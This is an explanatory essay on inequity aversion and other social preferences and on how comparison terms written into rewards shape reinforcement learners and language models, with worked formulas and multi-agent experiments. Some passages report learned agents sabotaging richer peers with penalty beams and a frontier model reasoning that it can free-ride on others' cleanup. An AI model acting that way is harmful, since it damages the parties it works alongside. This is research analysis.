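# Social preferences in learned agents and what they do to reward design

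## Rewards, contracts and agents that compare themselves with others

An agent has a social preference if other parties' payoffs consistently affect its choices. A worwho quits a decent job because a colleague earns more for the same work shows one, and so does a person who gives part of a windfall to a stranger. Economists have measured such preferences in people for over forty years, mostly with simple games and modest sums of money. These preferences now matter for artificial intelligence too, because developers direct AI systems with rewards, much as firms direct staff with pay, and the standard theory of rewards assumes that an agent responds only to its own rewards. The term describes only choices, so it can apply to a program whether or not the program has feelings.

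### Two workers and one task

Suppose a company hires Ada and Ben to label photographs. The company is the principal, which sets the reward. Ada and Ben are the agents, whose behaviour the reward is meant to direct. The contract is the rule that sets each agent's pay based on what the company can observe.

*Optimal Incentive Contracts under Inequity Aversion* (Englmaier and Wambach, 2005) adopts the standard setting from earlier theory, in which the principal sees the profit at the end of the period but cannot write a contract on the agent's effort. Effort only changes the probability of a good result, so the contract has to pay for profit in the hope of encouraging effort that the principal cannot see.

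The company in the example pays per label but wants accurate labels. Under that contract, 1,000 careless labels earn more than 600 careful ones, though the company would prefer the 600. This is reward misspecification, where the reward ranks outcomes differently from the principal's real aims. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions the performance measure encourages (here, working fast) and the actions that create value for the principal (here, checking). The two problems usually occur together, but a count of labels would distort little if the fast labellers were also the careful ones.

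Now suppose Ada and Ben do the same work equally well, and the company pays Ada 8 and Ben 12. Economists have long known that Ada may judge her 8 by comparing it with Ben's 12, although the standard theory assumes she considers only her own pay. Englmaier and Wambach open with a 1992 passage in which Paul Milgrom and John Roberts warn that people judge their pay by what others in their reference group earn, and that this constrains any use of incentive pay. The reference group is the set of parties with whom an agent compares its payoff.

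Suppose Ada's utility falls by half a unit for each unit by which Ben's pay exceeds hers. Ben's 12 is 4 more than her 8, so her 8 is worth only 6 to her. She would prefer a contract that paid each of them 7, even though she would earn one unit less. An offer of 7 from a firm where she has nobody to compare herself with would also tempt her to leave. The gap may affect Ben too. If his utility falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit of his lead, his 12 is worth 11 to him. The company then pays 8 and 12 but gets the behaviour it would get by paying 6 and 11 to agents who don't compare their pay.

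### When the agent is a trained system

Ada could also be software. A learned agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after them. An algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. A language model first learns to predict how a text continues from a very large stock of human writing, and it produces text by making such predictions one after another.

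Developers then usually train the language model further with a reward. For a task such as writing a helpful answer, nobody can state that reward as a formula. So developers collect human judgements about which outputs are better, train another model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its scores as the reward. The reward model is a performance measure like the count of labels, and it can go wrong in the same way.

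The comparison with employment is imperfect because a contract acts on preferences Ada already has, while a training reward forms the learner's dispositions. After training, though, people give the system tasks with scores, budgets or promised payments attached. The system then resembles Ada, because it already has tendencies from training, and the person who sets the new reward may not know what they are.

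### Writing the comparison as a formula

Much of the work on social preferences starts from one formula. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, set out to explain a puzzle: people share fairly evenly when two of them bargain, yet they accept extremely lopsided outcomes in competitive markets. For two parties they proposed

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

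where x is the agent's own payoff, y is the other party's, and "max" keeps a difference if it is positive and otherwise replaces it with zero. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. The envy weight α is what the agent loses per unit by which the other is ahead. The guilt weight β is what it loses per unit by which it is ahead itself. Ada's α in the example was 0.5 and Ben's β was 0.25.

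An agent with both weights above zero is inequity-averse, which means it will give up some of its own payoff to reduce a gap if the loss is small enough. Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that α is at least as large as β, because earlier experiments suggested that people mind being behind more than being ahead.

Here, "envy" and "guilt" are only names for two slopes. The name "guilt" is slightly unfortunate, because economists also use "guilt aversion" to mean a reluctance to fall short of what another person expects. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, group guilt aversion with reciprocity as preferences that depend on beliefs, separate from preferences over who gets how much.

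With more than two parties, the agent compares itself with each of the others, and the formula averages the penalties over them. Gaps among the others do not affect the result. The formula does not specify who the others are. Fehr and Schmidt included everyone in the same laboratory game, which is reasonable for strangers who arrive as equals, and said that who counts in other settings is an empirical question. They cite Truman Bewley's finding that workers in non-unionised firms compared themselves only within their own firm, and a study in which teachers' unions considered pay in other school districts when bargaining. Englmaier and Wambach treat the principal as the other party, so a worker compares the wage with the profit the firm keeps.

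Other formulas describe different comparisons, and a designer who picks the wrong one will predict the wrong behaviour. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels replaced the pairwise gaps with the agent's own share of the total. Their agent likes money and dislikes a share above or below the average. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin gave weight to the payoff of the worst-off party and to the sum of all payoffs. Their agent will let another party get far ahead as long as nobody loses by it.

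An agent that cares about relative standing has a negative guilt weight β, so it values being ahead for its own sake. Fehr and Schmidt excluded such people from their main model but said plainly that they exist. The formula can describe a wider range of preferences if α and β can each be positive or negative. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) interpret a positive α with a negative β as spite. They interpret a negative α with a positive β as a concern for efficiency, since such an agent values the other's payoff whether it is behind or ahead.

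In Rabin's 1993 model of reciprocity, people want to be kind to those who treat them kindly and to hurt those who mean them harm, so the intention behind a payoff matters as well as the payoff itself.

### Where the predictions part

The table illustrates the differences with a few choices. Each pair gives the agent's payoff first and the other party's second. In the last column, the agent can accept 2 while the other party gets 8, or refuse and leave both with nothing.

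| What the agent cares about | (5, 5) or (6, 12) | (5, 5) or (6, 2) | (2, 8) or (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | (6, 12) | (6, 2) | accepts |
| Inequity aversion | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | refuses |
| Own share of the total | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | refuses |
| Worst-off party and total | (6, 12) | (5, 5) | accepts |
| Relative standing | (5, 5) | (6, 2) | refuses |
| Reciprocity | (6, 12) | (6, 2) | depends on how the offer arose |

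The weights behind these answers are illustrative. The inequity-averse agent has α = 0.5 and β = 0.4. The agent in the third row subtracts 50 times the squared distance between its share and one half, and treats (0, 0) as an equal split. The agent that cares about the worst-off and the total gives half its weight to its own payoff and a quarter to each of the other two. The status-seeker adds half its lead or subtracts half its deficit.

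In the first choice, the inequity-averse agent values (6, 12) at 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the equal option at 5, so it gives up one unit of its own payoff to avoid falling behind. The agent that cares about the worst-off and the total takes (6, 12), because both the smallest payoff and the sum are higher.

Inequity aversion and concern for relative standing give the same results whenever the agent is behind and differ only when it can get ahead, as the middle column shows. The outcome (6, 2) is worth 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 to the inequity-averse agent and 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 to the status-seeker. Tests that only put the agent behind therefore cannot distinguish a dislike of unequal outcomes from a wish to win.

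Inequity aversion and concern for one's own share look identical in the table and are mostly the same with two parties, but they can lead to different choices with three. Suppose an agent and a colleague hold 4 units each, a leader holds 7, and the agent may remove 3 units from either of the others without losing any of its own. Removing them from the leader leaves everyone with 4. Removing them from the colleague leaves the agent with 4, the colleague with 1 and the leader with 7. The agent has a third of the total either way, so an agent that cares only about its share is indifferent, while an inequity-averse agent strictly prefers to remove them from the leader. Fehr and Schmidt used this difference to argue against the Bolton–Ockenfels model, because in experiments people who contribute to a common pot overwhelmingly punish those who do not, rather than each other.

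Payoffs alone cannot show whether a refusal is reciprocity, which is a response to the other player's intentions. Sally Blount tested this in 1995 with an offer of the kind in the last column. Sometimes the other player chose the offer deliberately and sometimes a random device produced it, and the recipient knew which. Some recipients refused unequal offers even from the random device, so some people do dislike the gap itself. But recipients demanded significantly more when a person had chosen the offer. An α estimated from ordinary bargaining therefore combines dislike of the gap with a response to intentions, and Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their weights may stand in for the latter.

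### Four thresholds

Simple algebra turns the two weights into predictions about behaviour. Researchers usually test these predictions in an allocation game, in which a player chooses how to divide payoffs between itself and others.

In the dictator game, the plainest of these, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Let the sum be 1 and the gift s, up to one half. The dictator keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so

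U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = 1 − β + s(2β − 1)

and this rises with s only if β exceeds 1/2. Each unit given away costs one unit and closes the gap by two, which is where the half comes from. With 10 to divide and β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and an equal split is worth 5. With β = 0.4 keeping everything is worth 6, and the dictator gives nothing.

In the dictator game, the formula allows only gifts of nothing or half, but in one well-known experiment that Fehr and Schmidt report, about 60 percent of people gave something in between. They acknowledge this failure and attribute it to the linear penalty for being ahead. A penalty whose loss per unit falls as the lead shrinks produces gifts in between.

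In the ultimatum game the recipient can refuse, and a refusal leaves both players with nothing. A responder who accepts a share s below one half is behind by 1 − 2s and gets

U = s − α(1 − 2s)

Refusing gives the responder zero, so the responder accepts if s(1 + 2α) is at least α and refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a quarter of the sum when α = 0.5, a third when α = 1, and 4/9 when α = 4. It stays below one half however large α is, because an offer of half creates no gap and refusing it would only forfeit the money.

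If the guilt weight β exceeds 1, an agent that is ahead will destroy its own money when that is the only way to close the gap. Each unit burned costs the agent one and narrows the gap by one, so its utility changes by β − 1. At payoffs of 10 and 4, an agent with β = 0.6 has a utility of 6.4, which falls to 6 if it burns a unit. An agent with β = 1.2 would go from 2.8 to 3 and would keep burning until the payoffs were equal. Fehr and Schmidt found this so implausible in people that they ruled it out by assumption, but someone could choose such a β for a program. An agent with β between 1/2 and 1 shares money but does not burn it.

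The last threshold concerns harm to others. Let an agent be behind, and let it pay k to cut the other's payoff by d, with the other still ahead afterwards. It loses k directly, and the gap shrinks by d − k. The change in utility is

−k + α(d − k) = αd − (1 + α)k

which is positive if d/k exceeds (1 + α)/α. Return to Ada, with α = 0.5, for whom this ratio is 3. At 8 against 14 her utility is 5. If she can pay 1 to take 4 from Ben, the payoffs become 7 and 10 and her utility rises to 5.5. If her 1 removes only 2 from him, it falls to 4.5. Cheap sabotage attracts her and expensive sabotage does not.

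The condition that the other stays ahead matters because once Ben has come down to her level, further damage does not benefit an inequity-averse Ada, and it lowers her utility if β is positive. A status-seeker would continue as long as the damage to Ben was large enough relative to what she gave up. Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game is the same trade. The responder gives up s to destroy the proposer's 1 − s, and the ratio (1 − s)/s exceeds (1 + α)/α exactly when s is below α/(1 + 2α).

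These thresholds change in larger groups because the formula averages over the other players. In a group of n, a player who is ahead of everyone and can give a unit to only one of them does so only if β exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 1/2 for two players and 5/6 for six. Reducing a single rival's payoff also becomes less worthwhile. A player who is behind all the others does it only if the rival loses more than (n − 1)(1 + α)/α units for each unit the player gives up. With α = 0.5, that threshold is 3 for two players and 12 for five. An agent that compares itself with only one salient rival, instead of averaging, would behave as if the group had two members.

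### When the weights do not show

An agent can put large weights on inequity and still act as if it had none. Fehr and Schmidt's best example is a market game in which nine sellers each offer a share of a sum to one buyer, who can accept the highest offer. In all four countries where researchers ran the game, offers rose within five or six rounds until the buyer took practically everything. The model predicts this for any α and β. No seller can prevent an unequal outcome, because another seller will make the deal, so even a very inequity-averse seller does better by outbidding the others and earning more than they do.

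Cooperation also depends on the setting. In a public good game, each player may put money into a common pot that benefits everyone, but gets back less than one unit for each unit they put in. Fehr and Schmidt pooled a dozen experiments with 1,042 people and found that 73 percent contributed nothing in the final round. In one experiment, most players contributed almost nothing at first, but when the same players could pay to reduce each other's income, roughly 80 percent contributed everything. The difference was that they could now act on envy at a cost of about 0.2 units per unit of punishment, which is a d/k of 5.

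In experiments where workers chose their effort after learning their wage, employers could have paid the minimum because several workers competed for each job. They paid well above it, and better-paid workers put in more effort. Fehr and Schmidt explain this with the guilt weight. A worker whom a generous wage has put ahead of the employer can close that gap by working harder. When workers can't choose their effort, wages collapse, even with the same preferences on both sides. So an agent that looks selfish under one contract may not be selfish, and may stop looking so under a new contract that lets it change the gap.

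### What the weights are in people

Fehr and Schmidt assumed values for α and β rather than estimating them. They chose a distribution that fits the ultimatum game, where about 71 percent of offers lie between 40 and 50 percent of the sum and fewer than 4 percent lie below 20 percent. They set α to 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for 30 percent, 1 for 30 percent and 4 for the other 10 percent, which gives a mean of 0.85. They set β to 0 for 30 percent, 0.25 for 30 percent and 0.6 for 40 percent, which gives a mean of 0.315. Later writers have often mistaken these assumptions for measurements.

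Generous offers in the ultimatum game are weak evidence of guilt. A proposer with no guilt weight should still offer responders from such a population about a third of the sum, because lower offers are too likely to be refused.

For actual estimates the best source is Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, which pools 289 of them from 40 articles. The average α is 0.467, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The average β is 0.331, with a range from 0.266 to 0.396. (Some papers cite 0.426 and 0.290 instead. Those come from an earlier version, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, which had 85 estimates from 26 articles.)

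With these average values, the thresholds predict that a person refuses less than about 24 percent of a sum, pays 1 to cut a better-off peer's payoff only if the cut is more than about 3.1, never destroys their own money to reduce a lead, and gives nothing as a dictator. The last prediction is plainly wrong about many people, because a large minority have a β above 1/2 even though the average is below it. A principal who designs rewards for the average agent will misjudge most actual agents.

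The estimates also depend on the task. The pooled α is about 0.83 in games where the payoff depends on what the other player does, and about 0.24 when people choose among divisions set by the experimenter. Our average person would need a cut of 2.2 per unit spent in the first setting and 5.2 in the second. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that the strategic games pick up reciprocity as well as a concern for equity, which fits Blount's result. β is instead lower in the strategic games, as people appear to mind being ahead more when the lead is entirely their own doing.

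The estimates give weak support to two of the original assumptions. Of 145 estimates of α, 57 are zero or negative, so much of the evidence shows people who do not mind another's lead or even value it. The average α is higher than the average β, but the difference is not statistically reliable, and α was the larger in only 57 of the 140 cases with an estimate of both. A correction for possible selective publication lowers α to about 0.34 and raises β to about 0.40, which would reverse the order. Nunnari and Pozzi see no compelling evidence of such bias, so the uncorrected values seem the better guide, but even these do not firmly support the claim that people mind being behind more than being ahead. Researchers who test AI systems sometimes rely on that claim anyway. For example, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, took it as the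 human norm when they reported the opposite order in a small language model.

The two weights are also almost uncorrelated (0.04 across those 140 cases). Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61 percent of randomly drawn groups of four would contain people able to sustain cooperation by punishment, roughly in line with the experiment. The low correlation weakens this calculation, which assumed that people with a high α also have a high β.

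Finally, no single pair of numbers describes a person's preferences in all circumstances. Fehr and Charness review evidence that merit, luck and equality of opportunity affect how people judge a division. Ada might not mind Ben getting 12 if he had labelled 50% more photographs than she had.

### How comparison enters a trained system

Any sensitivity a learned agent has to what others receive must come from its training. It can arise in three main ways.

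The most direct way to give learned agents social preferences is to write them into the reward. A developer who trains several reinforcement learners together can take each learner's points from the task, subtract α times the gap when another is ahead and β times the gap when it leads, and train on the result. If α is 0.5, a learner that earns 8 while its peer earns 12 receives a reward of 6, and training pushes it towards behaviour that makes such gaps rarer. With this method the developer knows the weights, having chosen them, but the weights alone don't determine how the learner responds to a gap. It may help the one behind, hold back, or hinder the one in front, depending on which the environment makes easiest. The four thresholds give a first guess at which it will do.

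A reward can also depend on comparison with others when nobody has written a term for fairness or envy into it. Relative scoring is a training or pay rule that rewards an agent according to how its results compare with others'. If the company gives a bonus to whichever of Ada and Ben labels more photographs, Ada can improve her chances by spoiling Ben's work as well as by labeling more herself. A program whose score is its own result minus a rival's has the same incentive, because taking a point from the rival raises its score as much as gaining one. The rule makes being ahead valuable to the agent, as a concern for relative standing would. But the program may have learned only to win that one contest. Training has given it a lasting concern for relative standing only if it keeps sacrificing its own results to stay ahead in tasks where the reward no longer depends on rivals.

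The last way agents can acquire social preferences is imitation. Language models learn from a great deal of writing by people who compare themselves with others, and then from people's judgements of the models' answers. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, argue that both stages leave models with preference-like tendencies. Developers intend some of these, such as caution and politeness, while others come from the text unplanned. The judgements are used to train a reward model. If raters tend to prefer generous or fair-sounding answers, the reward model will learn to score them higher, and the language model will learn to produce them.

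In this case nobody chose a value for α or β, and the values are hard to estimate afterwards. An even split from a language model may reflect a stable aversion to unequal payoffs, or it may equally reflect a learned tendency to give answers that raters approve of, which might change with the wording. In the reasoning that some models write before answering, Cook and colleagues also found signs that the models recognise the classic games and draw on the economics literature about them. A model that has read about the dictator game can give the textbook answer, so its answer may be weak evidence of how it would divide anything else.

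## Comparison terms written into a reinforcement learner's reward

Researchers have written comparison terms into learners' rewards for about 25 years, mostly with small groups of identical programs in simple games.

### Early learners with a fairness term

The economist Herbert Gintis named an agent with Fehr–Schmidt preferences *Homo egualis*, as a counterpart to the selfish *Homo economicus*. In 2001, Ann Nowé, Johan Parent and Katja Verbeeck applied the idea to groups of learning programs. Their programs learn selfishly for a while and then compare rewards. The program that is ahead stops using its most rewarding action for a time so that another can catch up. If two programs are rewarded for meeting but each gets a higher reward at a different place, they end up alternating between the two places.

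In *Artificial Agents Learning Human Fairness* (2008), de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck trained learners directly on Fehr–Schmidt utility instead of the raw payoff. The learners adjust a number, such as an offer, by trial and error. In the ultimatum game and similar bargaining games, they settled on divisions compatible with those that people reach. All payoffs in such games arrive at once, though, so the gap between players' payoffs is easy to calculate.

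### A running score for each agent

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, wanted to use the formula in games that last many steps, where rewards arrive at different times. Suppose Ada picks an apple at step 10 and Ben picks one at step 14. Comparing their rewards one step at a time would put Ada ahead at step 10 and Ben ahead at step 14, without showing that their totals are equal by the end.

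Their solution is to give each agent a running score:

e_j(t) = γλ·e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here r_j(t) is what agent j earns at step t. The learner multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1, for each step it lies in the future. Together, γ and λ set how fast past earnings fade. An apple adds 1 to the score when the agent eats it, γλ at the next step, and (γλ)² at the one after.

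Each agent i then trains on this reward:

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − [α/(N − 1)]·Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)]·Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Both sums run over the other N − 1 agents. This is the Fehr–Schmidt formula, except that the agent's own payoff is its reward at the current step, while the gaps between agents are calculated from their running scores. The agents also see everyone's running score at every step.

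Hughes and colleagues searched over many weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These aren't comparable to the human averages of 0.467 and 0.331, because this reward penalizes a gap at every step that it lasts. For example, with a discount factor γ = 0.99 and a fade rate λ = 0.975, an apple that puts an agent ahead of everyone brings a penalty of β at once, then a slightly smaller one at each later step. If the agent stays ahead throughout, the discounted total is β/(1 − γ²λ), or about 22.5β. With β = 0.05, the total penalty is 1.13, which exceeds the apple's reward of 1. Even this small guilt weight is therefore large enough that an agent would give up some of its own reward to reduce a lead. With λ = 0.9, the same β gives a total penalty of only 0.42, so anyone reusing the weights also needs the fade rate to reproduce the same preference.

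### A river to clean and an orchard to spare

Hughes and colleagues tested the envy term and the guilt term separately in two games. Each game has five agents on a grid. Each agent sees only a 15 × 15 window around itself and earns a reward of 1 per apple.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while the water supply is clean enough, and waste constantly builds up in the water. Each round starts with slightly too much waste for any apple to grow. Cleaning earns no reward and takes the cleaner away from the field, so each agent does best if somebody else cleans.

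In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. An empty spot has a 5 percent chance per step of growing an apple if at least three others are nearby, 2 percent with two, 0.5 percent with one, and no chance with none. If agents pick every apple in a patch, it never regrows. In both games, an agent can also fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hits by 50.

Ordinary learners did badly in both games. When all five agents carried the guilt term in Cleanup, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned a high total reward. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. The envy term didn't help in Cleanup. Fining a free rider makes free riding less rewarding, but it doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive.

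The results in Harvest were the opposite. The guilt term brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues think the signal is too noisy there, since whether it is safe to eat an apple depends on a layout that changes constantly. The envy term worked much better, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others when they over-harvested, and they learned to hold back. Each fine takes 50 reward from the target and 1 from the agent that fires the beam. That ratio is about ten times what an envious agent in a group of five needs to gain from hurting a better-off peer. The orchard survived, but the group lost a very large share of its reward to fines.

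Guilt gives an agent reason to cooperate only when enough others do, as a short calculation in the paper's appendix shows. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount d, and that x of the N agents cooperate. A defector with guilt weight β is ahead of only the cooperators, so its penalty is about β(d − c)x/N. Defecting stops being worthwhile when this penalty exceeds the gain, d − c, which requires βx/N > 1. So β must exceed 1, and the share of cooperators must exceed 1/β. Among selfish agents, a guilty agent that defects is ahead of few others, so it has little reason to cooperate.

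The damage from over-harvesting appears long after the act, so a learner has trouble connecting the two, but the gap between agents' rewards appears immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

They also built small versions of the dictator game, each with two agents in separate rooms and a button. Agents with the guilt term pressed a button that gave their own apples away. Agents with the envy term pressed one that removed a richer neighbour's apples, though this gained them no apples. Ordinary learners pressed neither, as the formula predicts.

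*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested more capable systems, current frontier models, in open-ended versions of both games. Each agent saw only its own reward, and none of the models fully resolved either dilemma. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

### Whether the term changes what is best

Developers often add extra rewards just to speed up learning, which is called shaping. Hughes and colleagues describe punishment in Harvest as shaping. Shaping is harmless if the learner still ends up with the policy that was best under the original reward, and Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 when this holds.

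Give every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, pay it an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole run the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) Only the starting potential is left, and the agent can't influence that. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any extra reward that depends on states and actions but doesn't have this form, some environment exists in which it changes the best policy.

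The comparison term used by Hughes and colleagues penalizes a reward gap at every step and never cancels the penalty when the gap closes, so it can change which action is best. For example, an inequity-averse agent that chooses payoffs of (5, 5) over (6, 2), with its own payoff listed first, gives up a unit it would have taken under the original reward.

A developer could build a version that has the guarantee by setting Φ to minus the current penalty. The agent would then lose reward when a gap opens and regain it when the gap closes. But given enough training, it would settle on the same policy as a selfish agent facing the same peers. A comparison term with the guarantee therefore can't make an agent sacrifice anything for fairness in the long run.

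With several learners, the theorem's guarantee is slightly weaker. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2011 that potential-based terms preserve a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. They can still affect which equilibrium the learners reach. A refunding term might therefore guide a group to a cooperative equilibrium that already exists, but it can't create one. The argument in Hughes and colleagues' appendix relies on the comparison term changing the payoffs so that cooperation becomes stable. If that is right, a developer who removes the term and continues training should expect the cooperation to fade.

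### Comparing with a standard

Rewards can also involve comparison without making the agent care about anyone else. In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2022), Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan gave simulated learners a reward with three parts: the task's own reward, its difference from what the learner expected, and its difference from an aspiration level. They learned faster and collected more task reward than ordinary learners in a wide range of environments. A place that yields less reward than the aspiration level becomes unattractive after a visit, so the learner moves on and explores. However, the learners did worse than they could have when comparisons were left unchecked or when many options were about equally good.

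The shaping theorem helps explain why comparison with a fixed standard is fairly safe. Subtracting a fixed number a from the reward at every step is the same as giving every state the potential a/(1 − γ). In a task that never ends, this doesn't change the best policy, so any benefit must come from better learning. Another agent's score is different because the learner may be able to change it, for instance by cleaning the river or firing the beam.

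The choice of standard still matters. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, 2026) models agents that search for a good strategy over 1,000 periods. Each agent draws strategies at random until one gives a reward at least as high as the agent's satisfaction threshold, then keeps that strategy. If agents know the true distribution of rewards, the best threshold is somewhat above the average reward.

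Landgren and colleagues then had groups of 100 agents estimate the distribution from their peers' rewards. Agents that looked at the whole group did slightly worse than agents that knew the true distribution. Agents that looked only at themselves and better-off peers did much worse, because they overestimated the typical reward. With normally distributed rewards, an agent at the average would estimate a mean about 0.8 standard deviations too high. An agent that aims to beat its better-off peers never settles on a strategy, so it doesn't keep a good one for long.

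This is weaker evidence about envy terms than it may seem, because the agents in the search model follow a fixed rule rather than learning a policy, and the comparison affects when they stop searching, not what they are rewarded for. An envy term also compares an agent only with peers who are doing better, but it changes the reward itself and can make it worthwhile to harm a peer, which no agent in the search model can do.

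### Aiming at a ratio

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, started from social psychology, where social value orientation describes how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. They turned it into a target angle. If an agent earns r and the others earn r̄ on average, its reward angle is

θ = arctan(r̄/r)

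and it trains on r − w·|θ* − θ|, where θ* is its target and w a weight. A target of 0° means that the agent wants everything for itself, 45° means that it wants as much as the others' average, and 90° means that it wants the others to have everything. An agent that earns 10 while the others average 5 is at about 27°, so with a target of 45° it pays a penalty for being ahead.

The experiment used populations of 30 agents, with five drawn at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. Equality in the table runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same.

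| Population | Harvest: total return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents with a 45° target are the closest relatives of inequity-averse ones. In Harvest they shared almost perfectly but earned little more than selfish agents. The angle measures only the ratio, so one apple each satisfies it as well as a hundred each. (McKee and colleagues chose w by testing populations of pure altruists, so a different weight might have served the 45° agents better.)

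Pure altruists earned much more in total, but a few agents got most of it. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some still had to eat them, so most agents took up the work that helps the group and a few specialised in collecting the reward.

Later work finds a similar split. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) trained four agents on the group's collective objective in Cleanup, and one came to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained five agents that valued the others' average outcome as well as their own. The group earned 1,530, but the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

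McKee and colleagues credit diversity with avoiding this split, but their evidence is at best suggestive. The mixed population in the table did very well in Cleanup, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so a milder target could explain part of the result. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed populations earned 764 against 666 for the uniform ones in Harvest and 6 against 1 in Cleanup, small differences given how much the runs varied. Among the mixed populations with high targets, wider variation went with somewhat higher median returns in Harvest, but the corresponding effect in Cleanup wasn't statistically significant.

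### Equality at a low level

The penalties for inequality are zero when everyone has the same amount, even if that amount is nothing, so learners can avoid them if none of them collects anything. If nobody has eaten, the first agent to eat an apple moves ahead of all the others, and a strong enough guilt term outweighs the reward for eating it.

Mohamed and colleagues retested Hughes and colleagues' agent with a newer learning algorithm. In Cleanup with five agents, those with a strong guilt term harvested nothing in any of the trial runs. With a weak guilt term, the groups earned 964 on average over eight new runs, against 248 for ordinary learners, and the poorest agent earned about 96 instead of 5. This confirms the original finding for guilt in Cleanup, but only within a limited range of weights on the guilt term.

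The penalty for being ahead discourages agents from eating apples just when cleaning has started to produce them. One explanation is that the running score counts only past earnings. An agent that has just eaten therefore looks far ahead of one that has been cleaning, although apples are about to grow for the cleaner too.

The retest went much worse in a version of Harvest with seven agents. Ordinary learners earned a total of 211, and inequity-averse ones averaged −1,935. Only the beam can produce such a loss. The 95 percent interval is ±4,576, so a few disastrous runs probably account for most of the loss. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other. Hughes and colleagues had also seen large losses to fines, but their groups still ended up with a sustainable harvest. The two studies differ in group size, learning algorithm and method of choosing weights, so it isn't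 clear which difference caused the collapse.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), another recent test of Harvest, found that the total reward of inequity-averse agents rose quickly, peaked and then settled well below the peak. Agents with a preference that combined altruism and fairness learned more slowly but ended up near that peak. All the methods produced fairly equal outcomes, so the inequity-averse agents ended up with about as much equality but a lower total reward.

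### Selfish partners and unequal ones

A guilt term restrains only the agents that have it. Suppose a guilty agent cleans the river while a selfish one eats the apples. The selfish agent gets ahead without any penalty. The guilty agent falls behind, but its guilt term penalizes only being ahead, so it has no new reason to stop cleaning or to punish the selfish agent. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are quite exploitable, which is why Cleanup needed a group made up almost entirely of them. The envy term protects better against exploitation, but it sacrifices a lot of reward because it works through fines.

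Most of these experiments use identical agents, so a gap in reward usually reflects a difference in behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) instead used a version of Harvest in which five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. The low earners fell behind whatever they did. With the Fehr–Schmidt term, they stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. With a social value orientation term, they aimed their beams at the high earners, because knocking one out for 25 steps narrowed the gap. Neither term distinguished a gap caused by unequal rewards per apple from one caused by selfish behaviour.

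Demir and colleagues propose replacing each agent's running score e with (e − e_min)/(e_max − e_min), where e_min and e_max are that agent's lowest and highest scores so far. They also let the developer give larger comparison weights to agents with more influence on the environment. With these changes, and with comparison limited to information that passes between nearby agents, both types of agent cooperated in Harvest and the targeted attacks stopped.

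Under the rescaling, an agent whose current and best-ever scores are both 1 counts as doing perfectly well, as does an agent whose scores are both 10. This is sensible if the difference comes from a fixed feature of the agents. But if an agent scores poorly because others have always exploited it, the rescaled comparison may hide the inequality that the term is supposed to correct.

### When others' rewards are hidden

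All the comparison terms so far depend on the rewards other agents receive. A simulation can provide these rewards. Outside a simulation, an agent can often see what others do but not what reward they receive for it, and companies have little reason to share their systems' rewards with competitors.

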